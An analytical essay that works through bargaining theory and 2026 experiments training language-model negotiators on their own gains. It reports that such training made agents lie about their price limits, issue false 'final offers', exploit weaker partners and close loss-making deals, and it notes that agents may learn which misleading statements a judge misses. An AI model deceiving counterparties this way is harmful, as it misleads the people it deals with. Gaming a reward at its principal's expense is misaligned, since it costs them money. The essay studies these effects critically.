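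The difficulty is that traders must be paid to report honestly. A seller whose cost is 50 can claim it is 60, collect whatever a seller with a cost of 60 would get, and save 10 on any sale. To prevent this, a procedure must leave the seller at least as well off for telling the truth, and it must do the same for buyers with high values. When every worthwhile trade must take place, these payments add up to more than the surplus the trades create.

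One way to make honesty worthwhile is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Each side's report then affects whether the trade happens, but not the price that side pays or receives. In the price example, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100. Each gains the full 40, and an outsider has to supply the remaining 40. If cost and value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the outsider pays 16.7 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the smallest subsidy that works, and it equals the average gain from trade.

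Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case is for the buyer and seller to name prices at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. Nash's rule would choose the same price from their reports. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 8.3. A seller with a cost of 60 asks for 65, a buyer with a value of 100 offers 75, and they trade at 70. But if the buyer's value is 80, it offers only 61.7, so they don't trade and a gain of 20 is lost.

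Under this procedure, trade takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, so about 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail. These are the least valuable trades, and the procedure still captures 84 per cent of the total possible gain. This is a reason not to read the theorem as a prediction that bargaining will go badly.

The theorem also does not cover every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, then has all four properties. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility also depends on how people value money. Parties who are sufficiently averse to risk, for example, may be able to trade efficiently despite their private information.

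The prosocial pairs of Cao and colleagues came close to the best total without a subsidy. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two agents shared a reward and no principal could withdraw an agent or feed it false values. A designer with that much control can avoid the problem, but a marketplace cannot if its principals supply the agents and the values.

An outsider could also pay the agents. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods for adjusting agents' rewards usually assume central control over everyone's training. In their system, a separate program learns to offer payments based on the outcomes it observes, with the goal of raising the agents' total welfare while paying as little as possible. They tested it in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and each gets five times as much for a coin of its own colour.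 The learned payments produced significantly more welfare than a simpler hand-written scheme that spent the same amount. But someone has to provide the money. The program also first trained with access to the agents' own learning problem, before the researchers tested it on agents it could not inspect.

### Making cooperation conditional

Principals may be able to cooperate without outside money if each can see what the other's agent will do. In the choice game, suppose A's principal uses an agent that maximises joint surplus if it can verify that B's agent does the same, and otherwise maximises A's payoff. B's principal uses the equivalent agent for B. A then averages 7 and B averages 6. If B's principal switches to an agent that always maximises B's payoff, A's agent switches to maximising A's payoff, and B's average falls to 6 − 6p, so B's principal no longer gains by switching.

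Contracts can achieve something similar. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, principals can make any Pareto-efficient outcome of a game its only equilibrium. In the item example, A could pay its agent only for a score of at least 7, and B could pay only for at least 6. The agents would then agree on (7, 6), and neither principal could gain by raising its target alone, since no deal would then meet both targets. But targets of 10 and 3 would sustain (10, 3) in the same way, so the theorem shows that a fair deal is possible, not that we should expect one.

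Letting principals revise their contracts need not undo this. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines firms like those of Fershtman and Judd, but lets owners renegotiate with their managers before the contracts become public. The owners can then coordinate on any result that earns them at least as much as the ordinary delegation outcome, up to the highest joint profit. In the example above, this could raise each firm's profit from 288 to as much as 450, at the customers' expense.

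These arrangements all require the parties to verify the contract or reward that actually governs the agent. For a language model, a published training reward may not be enough, because its principal can add private instructions or substitute another model. The commitment must also be in place before the other side makes an irrevocable choice. If B has already deployed an own-payoff agent and p is above 1/2, A does better by yielding than by carrying out its threat. Verifying the reward also doesn't prevent false reports of value, so B's agent could pass the check and still maximise a joint surplus computed from numbers B invented.

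### Improving only the failures

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest aim they call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play a game that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. Nobody has to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

Most reforms that look appealing fail this test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken, in which each hopes the other will give way, or simply receive $5 each. Which option is better depends on how they would have played. The same is true of the choice game when p is above 1/2. If B was going to yield, replacing the game with a guaranteed (7, 6) leaves A 3 points worse off.

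A safe improvement could instead change only what happens after a breakdown. Suppose two own-payoff agents bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, A takes the book, B takes the balls and nobody gets the hats. A breakdown is then worth 4 to A and 3 to B instead of nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this kind of construction renegotiation. The principals' programs first compute the default outcome and, if it is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for both principals.

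Agents may bargain harder once failure is less harmful, which would raise p. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, the agents play with altered payoffs, so here each principal would tell its agent to treat the fallback as worth 0. The agents would then face the same game as before, and negotiations should break down equally often, but the principals would receive 4 and 3 when they do.

This depends on an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally: agents must play two games in matching ways if the games' outcomes can be matched one to one, preserving the games' structure, and neither game contains an option that is always worse than another. That is plausible for a program that sees only payoffs, but less certain for a language model that can read in its instructions that the fallback isn't really worth zero. The principals must also be able to trust each other's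 instructions, because a principal whose agent secretly counts the fallback at its true value can risk being tougher.

The guarantee also holds only for a given pair of agents. With the fallback in place, two own-payoff agents average 7 − 3p and 6 − 3p, which is better for each principal than yielding whenever p is below 1. A principal that would have chosen a joint-surplus agent to avoid a breakdown no longer has a reason to. If B would have yielded without the fallback but doesn't with it, A's average drops from 10 to 7 − 3p. A change that is safe for the agents already chosen can therefore still hurt a principal by changing which agents principals choose.

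## Training language models on one side's surplus

A principal who chooses an agent independently will often want one rewarded for the principal's own gain. In 2026 several research groups trained language models this way to haggle over prices, and their agents got much better prices than larger models without this training. The one group that also measured honesty found that it fell with training, and that two trained copies bargaining with each other failed to reach deals that would have benefited both sides.

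### A buyer trained to haggle

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026) trains a model to buy products from a seller model. With verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward from facts it can check, such as the final price, so nobody has to rate the conversation.

The buyer and seller start as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only the buyer is trained. They bargain for up to six rounds over products from Amazon, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer is given its budget B and the seller its cost C. Each message contains private reasoning, a short statement to the other side and a formal move, such as an offer or an acceptance. If the seller tries to sell below its cost, the program intercepts the move, so the buyer can't profit from such a sale.

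If the two agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|,

cut off at −1 and 1. In the price example, where the budget is 100 and the cost is 60, a price of 60 earns 1, a price of 80 earns 0.5 and a price of 100 earns 0. No deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. For some products the cost is higher than the budget. Since the seller can't go below its cost, any deal then earns −1 and the buyer does best to walk away.

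This is the own-payoff reward divided by the available surplus. The scaling keeps expensive products from dominating training, but it also makes saving $1 out of a possible $2 count as much as saving $100 out of a possible $200. A principal who cares about total spending would value the $100 saving more.

Each training step used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. The researchers describe four phases over 60 steps. The untrained buyer opened close to its full budget, and in the first 12 steps it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20, its opening offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. The average reward stopped rising because a few excellent deals only offset the many deadlocks, which earned zero. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in agreement. From about step 30 it lowered them again, but around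 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

The researchers credit the last phase to persuasion. Better timing of concessions could also explain it, since the results don't separate the effect of the buyer's words from that of its offers. Either way, unlike the 2017 agents, this buyer got plenty of practice during the deadlock phase in conversations where a harsh demand earned nothing.

The table compares the trained buyer with larger models, first in bargaining against the seller used in its training and then against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model it did not face in training.

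| Buyer | Parameters | Reward, practice seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| Untrained Qwen | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 0.32 | 91.8% | 0.12 | 92.6% |

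The results against the GPT-5.4 seller contain an inconsistency. The researchers report 0.41 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its average share of the surplus in completed deals, although a quarter of its negotiations failed. If 0.41 is the figure for completed deals, the average over all negotiations is about 0.31, still well above the 0.17 that GPT-5.4 would get on the same reading.

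### What the buyer's reward leaves out

The reward does not include the seller's gain. Whenever a worthwhile deal closes, the two shares of the surplus add up to 1, so the deal rate also measures the total surplus. Against the practice seller, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 closed deals equally often, so the total was the same, but the seller's part was about 0.15 with the trained buyer and 0.52 with GPT-5.4. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer gained more while the total fell from 0.91 to 0.75. A joint-surplus reward would have ranked the trained buyer second to last among buyers facing that seller.

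The reward also contains nothing for honesty. In one test the product was a cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25 and then said, "$30? I can go no higher." It got the cologne for $30 and a reward of 0.79, though it could have gone $26 higher. The untrained buyer's mistake was to reveal its limit, and it could have avoided that by keeping quiet about its budget. But a reward based on price gives an agent no reason to prefer silence to a false ultimatum. (The seller had bluffed too, by claiming it couldn't go below $30.)

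Future dealings don't count either, because each negotiation starts afresh with a seller that remembers nothing. A buyer can therefore improve on a "final" offer without losing credibility. A company that buys from the same supplier every month would want to protect its credibility, and might also want the supplier to stay in business. The researchers treat any softness towards the other side as a weakness. They describe general-purpose models as showing "artificial empathy" when a seller begs for a better price, although GPT-5.4 earned almost the same reward against a begging seller (0.38) as against an ordinary one (0.40).

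### One seller and several buyers

In July 2026 several of the same researchers published a sequel, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the seller learns. The seller has one item and three possible buyers, all copies of the trained haggler. One buyer has a low budget, one a middling budget and one a budget at or slightly above the list price, but the seller doesn't know which is which. All three must open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, so the seller can infer almost nothing from their first offers. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer.

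The seller's reward is its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost, capped at 1. The cap removes any incentive to charge more than the list price. The seller receives 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it offers to sell below cost.

At first the seller tried to sell below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but it learned not to over the first 12 training steps. It then closed more deals, but at prices near its cost and with whichever buyer was closest to accepting. After step 30 it learned to quote all three buyers a high price, see who raised their offer most and concentrate on that buyer. On new products it closed 82.8 per cent of negotiations, and 99.5 per cent of its deals were with the buyer who had the highest budget. GPT-5.1 without this training closed 68.0 per cent of negotiations, and only 38.2 per cent of its deals were with the highest-budget buyer.

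Finding the buyer with the highest budget raises the joint surplus as well as the seller's profit. In one example, a stroller caddy costs the seller $18.75, and the three buyers have budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the second buyer would create a joint surplus of $7.08, and a sale to the third would create $19.62. The trained seller sold to the third buyer for $32.50, which gave the seller a profit of $13.75 and the buyer a surplus of $5.87.

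Liu and colleagues don't report total gains, but a rough calculation is possible if we assume that the cost is always 54 per cent of the list price, as it is for the caddy, that a seller who misses the top buyer sells to the next one, and that failures are unrelated to the buyers' budgets. The second pair of rows covers a harder test, in which five buyers had random budgets and chose their own opening offers.

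| Test | Seller | Seller's gain (% of list price) | Total gain (% of list price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Trained | 27 | 44 |
| Three buyers | GPT-5.1 | 6 | 22 |
| Five buyers | Trained | 25 | 32 |
| Five buyers | GPT-5.1 | 19 | 40 |

With three buyers, training on the seller's gain alone roughly doubled the joint surplus, because most of the value lay in finding the right buyer. With five, finding a good buyer was easier, because the one with the largest budget usually made the highest opening offer. The trained seller held out for better prices, so it closed only 70.7 per cent of these negotiations, compared with 95.1 per cent for GPT-5.1. It still earned more for its principal than GPT-5.1 did, but the joint surplus was probably lower.

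The reward again allowed false claims. In the caddy example, the seller told the eventual buyer in its first message that it could not accept less than the list price of $34.99, then accepted $32.50 in its fifth.

### Bargaining with private information

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, published in May, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty, which neither of these studies did. Their experiments used ten everyday goods, such as rice, salt and bananas. For each good, they drew the seller's minimum from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's maximum from the upper half. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum is between $2.10 and $3.00, so there is always a price that suits both.

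In each of up to six rounds, the two agents send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer or neither. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew only its range.

They tested five models without further training, each against a copy of itself, in 80 negotiations per condition. GPT-5.2, which could see both sides' true limits, then judged the transcripts. It scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies about the agent's limit, 1 means misleading claims, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and 3 and 4 mean increasing openness. It scored credulity on a similar scale, from ignoring everything the other side says to trusting it fully.

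The table shows the informed agent's surplus share and honesty score when only one agent was informed.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Its honesty | Informed buyer's share | Its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.23 |

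Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, but in all ten cases it took well under half. This happened even though the informed agents were misleading on average and their uninformed counterparts were slightly credulous, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69. When both agents were informed, they split the surplus roughly equally.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents' claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed agents moved it in their own favor with extreme opening demands. Such demands may be easier to make without knowing the other side's limit. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay at most $2.40 for rice has no reason to ask for more, but a seller who knows only the range can start near $3.00. In one printed dialogue where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's private notes describe this plan.

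The informed agents might have done even worse if they couldn't lie, and nobody tested this, so the result doesn't show that lying was useless. A plot of each model's honesty against its average gain shows that the models differ in honesty but not in gain. But a model that plays both sides and nearly always reaches a deal must average about half the surplus, however much it lies, so the plot can't show whether honesty reduces a model's gain.

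In individual dialogues, sellers have sold above their minimum both after misstating it and after disclosing it truthfully. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a minimum of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time, and later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. It sold at that price to a buyer whose maximum was $2.64, which gave it 74 per cent of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 seller truthfully gave $1.20 as its minimum for some bananas and still sold them for $1.55 to a buyer who would have paid $2.00, which gave it 44 per cent.

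### What training on gain did to honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using its own share of the surplus as the reward, or 0 if there was no deal. They trained either the buyer or the seller, gave that side full information, and kept the other side fixed and uninformed. The program ranked 16 attempts at each negotiation by reward and made the moves in the better attempts more probable. They ran all the training with each of two update rules, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each change differently.

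The table shows the changes from the untrained model. Prices run from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's limit.

| Trained side | Update rule | Price | Own gain | Own honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training made every agent better at bargaining and less honest, although the reward had no term for honesty. The sellers' deal rates also fell, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO, but higher prices more than made up for the lost deals. The CISPO seller's average price was 1.025, which is above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to buy elsewhere.

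A price like that is possible only because the untrained buyer sometimes pays more than its maximum. The program that trained the Amazon buyer intercepted such moves by the practice seller, but here the trained seller could profit from the buyer's mistakes. Part of its gain therefore comes from a weakness in its practice partner, as in the 2017 experiment.

The judge may have lowered its honesty scores partly in reaction to the tone of the whole conversation, since scores also fell by about 0.1 for the untrained sellers that faced the trained buyers. It may also be treating high asking prices as dishonest. In a negotiation over salt, a trained and an untrained seller open with almost equally bland messages, but the judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. The trained seller says it wants a fair price that benefits both parties and asks for $7.00, which is above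 the buyer's maximum of $6.17. It didn't know that maximum, so its opening message wasn't a lie, although it may have lied in the second round, which the researchers don't print.

When the researchers dropped the ranking step and trained the buyer on raw gains, its honesty still fell, by 0.30 with GRPO and 0.18 with CISPO.

### Why joint training favoured the seller

The researchers also trained a single model to play both sides against itself. Its deals ended up favouring the seller, and it closed fewer of them, though we might expect two equally skilled sides to settle in the middle. The table shows how the price changed with CISPO when the trained model played one side against the untrained model, and when it played both.

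| Who knows the other's limit | Trained buyer only | Trained seller only | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.062 | +0.109 | +0.056 |
| Only the seller | −0.122 | +0.094 | −0.040 |
| Only the buyer | −0.048 | +0.242 | +0.215 |
| Neither | −0.087 | +0.274 | +0.225 |

In each row, the last column is close to the sum of the other two. The model had learned to push prices up as a seller much better than to push them down as a buyer, so when it bargained with itself, the price moved in the seller's favour. The exception was when only the seller was informed, and the price then moved slightly in the buyer's favour.

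Nothing in the reward corrects this imbalance. A price change that helps one copy hurts the other by the same amount, so the model's average reward over both roles is half the deal rate at any price. Within each role, training still favours whatever gets that role a better price. A middle price would be stable only if both roles learned equally well to push and to refuse. Instead, when neither side was informed, the buyer's credulity rose by 0.16 and the seller's honesty fell by 0.43.

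Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't explain why the seller's side learned more. The untrained model may have been a poor buyer, so hard selling would earn more reward early in training. In the untrained model's salt negotiation, the buyer opens by offering its full $6.17. They trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so another model might learn more as the buyer.

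Joint training also reduced the total surplus the two sides captured. When only the buyer was informed, their combined share of the available surplus fell from 0.90 to 0.83 with CISPO. The main text reports losses of up to 0.14, but in the appendix that figure is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer. The losses were avoidable, since a fixed price of $2.10 for rice would have suited both sides every time. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not explain them, because it applies only when the two sides' ranges overlap.

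### A score fitted to human preferences

Price is not all that buyers care about. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. They then fitted a score for buyers, called MERIT, to those choices:

1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio.

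Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the gap between the most it would pay and the seller's cost. Negotiation power is the drop in price from the seller's first offer, divided by the gap between that offer and the cost. The acquisition ratio measures how similar the product bought is to the one the buyer wanted, using a language model's numerical representation of their descriptions. MERIT ranks a preferred negotiation above a rejected one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for profit alone.

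Suppose the seller in the price example first asks for 120 and the buyer gets exactly the product it wanted. At a price of 80, the buyer scores 2.20. At 100, it gains nothing from the trade but still scores 1.40, mostly for buying the right product. An agent trained to maximise this score would have a strong reason to buy at a poor price, though the score may describe how people judge a negotiation. Rewarding negotiation power is also odd, because the buyer scores higher at the same final price if the seller opens at 200 instead of 120.

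MERIT includes no term for the seller's gain or for honesty. Survey participants judged how well a buyer had done, so the score reflects what people want from their own agent, not from the other side's. Oh and colleagues also built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. In most of them, either side may misrepresent facts such as a product's quality. They report that allowing deception raised buyers' scores by 0.10 and the deal rate by 10.6 percentage points, but their table doesn't support those figures. For single products, the score rose by about 0.07 and the deal rate by 0.2 percentage points. The larger figures match the difference between deceptive markets with several products and those with one.

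The researchers explained the MERIT score to models in their instructions, and separately trained one model to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. They did not use MERIT as a reward for reinforcement learning. With the instructions, the average score of six recent models on single products rose from 1.58 to 1.75. One model given the instructions estimated the seller's cost and calculated its own score at different prices. One also wrote privately, "I need to make them think I might walk away." A score that tracks human preferences about buying can therefore still encourage bluffing.

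### Whether to reward honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that trained negotiators need careful reward design, external honesty constraints, or explicit training against deception. They tested none of these, so the choice among them depends mostly on argument.

A trainer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each dishonest statement, with a smaller penalty for a vague exaggeration than for a false figure. But lying would still be worthwhile whenever it raised the reward by more than the penalty. In the cologne negotiation, the seller had asked for $35 when the trained buyer claimed it could go no higher than $30. If the claim won the lower price, it raised the buyer's reward by 0.15, so a penalty would have to exceed 0.15 to outweigh the gain. The size needed differs for every product. A penalty also requires a judge, and the agent may learn which misleading statements the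 judge misses. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced deception with such a penalty, but their agent also became worse at its task.

A constraint forbids false statements, however much surplus they would gain. The Amazon buyer shows that this can work when a program can check exactly whether the agent has followed the rule. The untrained model offered more than its budget in about 10 per cent of test negotiations, and after training with the −1 penalty it did so in 0.1 per cent. Claims about an agent's own limit are nearly as easy to check, because the developer's system has the limit on record both during training and in use. The system could block "I can go no higher" whenever the agent's limit would allow a higher offer. Claims about other facts, such as the cost of flour, would be harder to check.

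An honesty rule should still let an agent keep its principal's limit secret. But if an honest buyer mentions its limit only when the limit is low, a seller can infer from the buyer's silence that the buyer could pay more. The agent would therefore have to decline to discuss its limit every time, even when the truth would help. In return, the other side has more reason to believe what the agent does say. That trust matters most when the parties value different things and need to find out who wants what, and less when they are only settling a price.

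The case for doing neither is that people expect bluffing when they haggle, so claims about a final offer mislead few of them. Dishonesty also gave the informed agents no obvious advantage, and a penalty based on an unreliable judge might change an agent's wording more than its conduct. But the uninformed models were somewhat credulous, and people who rarely haggle may be too. The best option is probably to constrain checkable statements of fact and leave other sales talk alone unless a trainer has a better way to measure it.

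Honesty rules would not prevent all the harm in these experiments. The buyer in the salt negotiation paid $6.50, 33 cents more than its maximum. A hard limit on the buyer's agent would have stopped the purchase, whatever the seller said.

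## Paying for agreement and the value of walking away

The buyer that overpaid for salt in the experiment just described was untrained, but training can also produce an agent that accepts bad deals if the reward sets the value of no deal too low. Trainers have a motive to set it low, because an agent that often fails to reach agreement looks broken. The toughest of the 2017 agents, for example, closed only 57 per cent of its negotiations with people.

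### What a failed negotiation is worth

In the price example, the buyer's principal gains 100 − p from a deal at price p and nothing without one. An agent whose reward matches these numbers accepts any price below 100. If the trainer adds a bonus k for closing, a deal earns the agent 100 − p + k, so it accepts any price up to 100 + k and its principal can lose as much as k. With a bonus of 20, the agent would pay 119 for something worth 100.

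A penalty of k for an impasse has the same effect, because only the difference between the rewards for a deal and an impasse matters. The agent then compares 100 − p with −k and again prefers any price below 100 + k.

A bonus for reaching agreement can also cost the principal money when every price is within budget. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100, and the seller always accepts 90 but accepts 70 only half the time and otherwise ends the talks. Offering 70 earns the buyer 15 on average, and offering 90 earns 10. With a bonus of 20, the agent's average reward is 25 for offering 70 and 30 for offering 90, so it offers 90 and the principal's average gain falls by a third.

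Some trainers make a less obvious mistake by replacing negative rewards with zero. A purchase at 110 then earns 0, the same as a refusal. The agent has no reason to overpay, but if closing earns a reward in most negotiations and is never penalized in the rest, the agent may learn to close at any price.

Paying people for agreement causes the same problem. The consultancy Vantage Partners warns in *Enabling Negotiators to Say No* that sales teams paid for closing will sign some deals they should have refused. It advises companies to work out their BATNA in advance and reward only deals that beat it.

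Impasse penalties are still in use. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the seller's worst feasible contract scores 0, its best scores 1, and no deal scores -0.3. The researchers note that their seller therefore "has no outside option". Suppose it can have a contract worth 0.5 now, or hold out for 0.7 and risk losing the deal. With the penalty, holding out is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. If no deal scored 0, the threshold would be 71 per cent, and for a company with another customer worth 0.3 it would be 50 per cent. The penalty makes sense in a simulation with no other customers. But the researchers also use it to score the trained sellers, so a company that has alternatives can't tell from their results how well such a seller would serve it.

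In *AI for Business*, a project at Arizona State University, Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026) trained an agent to divide camping supplies. It lost 1 point for walking away and half a point for the poorest possible deal. Training barely changed its results, but one intermediate version shows why the agreement rate is a poor target. It reached agreement in 91.5 per cent of negotiations, the same rate as the untrained model, but scored slightly less, 17.2 points compared with 17.6.

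### Imitation taught holding out and reinforcement taught closing

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that agents habitually closed deals because their reward scored bad deals and refusals the same. They built a simulated market for 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon. A buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, have up to ten rounds to agree. In about 35 per cent of cases the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so at least one side must lose from any deal and the right result is no deal.

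The agents use separate software commands to talk, make binding offers, accept or reject an offer, and end the talks. In free conversation, "I could maybe do $40" might be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. With separate commands, a program can compute each side's gain and detect every loss-making deal without interpreting the conversation.

The researchers first used this market to compare five existing models in 15,000 negotiations. Conceding quickly didn't produce more agreements. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had both the smallest share of the surplus, 24 per cent, and the lowest deal rate, 86 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate in both roles. Under pressure from o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations where no worthwhile price existed.

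They then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated selected negotiations that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the models bargained as buyer or seller against GPT-4.1, which was not trained.

The reward was

0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × commands that run + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus,

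where each part lies between 0 and 1. Consistency means not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones that either side has already rejected. The surplus share counts as 0 if there is no deal, and also if the agent makes a loss. In the price example, a well-behaved buyer earns 2.0 for a deal at 80, 1.5 for walking away and 1.5 for paying 110. The researchers' own definition of the game gives a loss-making deal a value of minus infinity, but this never reached the reward.

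The table shows selected results as percentages. The first four rows cover cases where a worthwhile price existed, and the last two cover cases where none did. The models never trained against o3-mini.

| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deals closed | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 | 49.3 | 99.0 |
| 14B seller: deals closed | o3-mini | 94.5 | 41.0 | 95.5 |
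| 8B buyer: share of surplus in deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| 8B buyer: share of surplus in deals | o3-mini | 11.2 | 36.1 | 11.6 |
| 8B seller: sales at a loss | GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 8B seller: sales at a loss | o3-mini | 4.0 | 0.25 | 6.5 |

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hold out for good terms from imitation and to close deals from reinforcement. Only closing a deal could earn a reward, and a sensible refusal never scored higher than accepting a bad deal. After both stages, most results were within 2 percentage points of their starting values.

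This explains the 8B seller's losses well, but it is less convincing about the surplus. The shares in the table count only completed deals, so a principal's average share is the listed share multiplied by the deal rate. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B seller got about 38 per cent of the available surplus before training and 40 per cent after reinforcement. After imitation it got at most 34 per cent, because it lost half the deals. Imitation had left this seller holding out too much, and correcting that through reinforcement was justified.

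The 8B buyer is the opposite case. Imitation made it tougher and better at closing, and its average surplus score rose from 12 to about 28 per cent. After reinforcement, it would have averaged at most 20 per cent even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement therefore lowered the score it was supposed to raise, and the lack of a penalty for losses doesn't explain that. The format terms in the reward, or the training method itself, may have pushed the buyer towards quick agreements.

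Under the same reward, the 14B seller sold at a loss in no more than 0.25 per cent of cases at every stage. A more capable model may keep to its limit without being rewarded for it, although two models are too few to tell. Bergemann and colleagues propose, but did not test, an explicit penalty for loss-making deals, more varied opponents, and a first phase of training that teaches the agent its limit before it starts to maximise surplus.

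### A floor below which refusal is better

*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the language-processing conference EMNLP, adds a penalty for poor deals. For a task with several items, let ρ be the agent's score divided by the highest score it could get. The reward is

- ρ if the deal has ρ of at least τ,
- −γ if the deal has a lower ρ,
- 0 if there is no deal.

The floor τ is 0.4 and the penalty γ is 0.5. In the item example, the deal (4, 9) just meets the floor for A's agent and earns it 0.4. The deal (10, 3) earns B's agent −0.5, so B's agent does better to refuse it, even though the deal would leave B 3 points better off than no deal.

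For price haggling, the researchers kept an ordinary surplus reward. They say the simulation stops sellers from going below cost, so every completed sale leaves the buyer with a gain. This is wrong because a seller's minimum doesn't protect a buyer. In one of their sample dialogues, an untrained buyer with a budget of $3,150 pays $4,250 for a used Volvo. The price reward doesn't need a floor because it becomes negative when the buyer overpays.

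They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a mixture of price and multi-item tasks, once with the floor and once without it. The practice partner was a fixed copy of the untrained model. The table compares the two agents on dividing items, dividing camping supplies, and a five-issue job contract that neither had seen in training. "Share" is the average ρ in completed deals, and "average" is that share multiplied by the deal rate, so failed negotiations count as 0.

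| Task | Opponent | No floor: share | Deals | Average | Floor: share | Deals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Practice partner | 0.55 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Items | GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 98% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 87% | 0.63 |
| Camping | Practice partner | 0.58 | 78% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 76% | 0.44 |
| Camping | GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 77% | 0.44 |
| Job contract | Practice partner | 0.63 | 91% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 83% | 0.58 |
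| Job contract | GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 99% | 0.59 |

The researchers stress the shares, which make the floor look much better than the averages do. The floor probably helped in the item game, where 50 per cent of deals with the practice partner were also Pareto-efficient, compared with 29 per cent without it. In the camping game, the principal did slightly worse with the floor. Each figure comes from 100 negotiations, and each reward was used in only one training run, so chance could account for most of these gaps.

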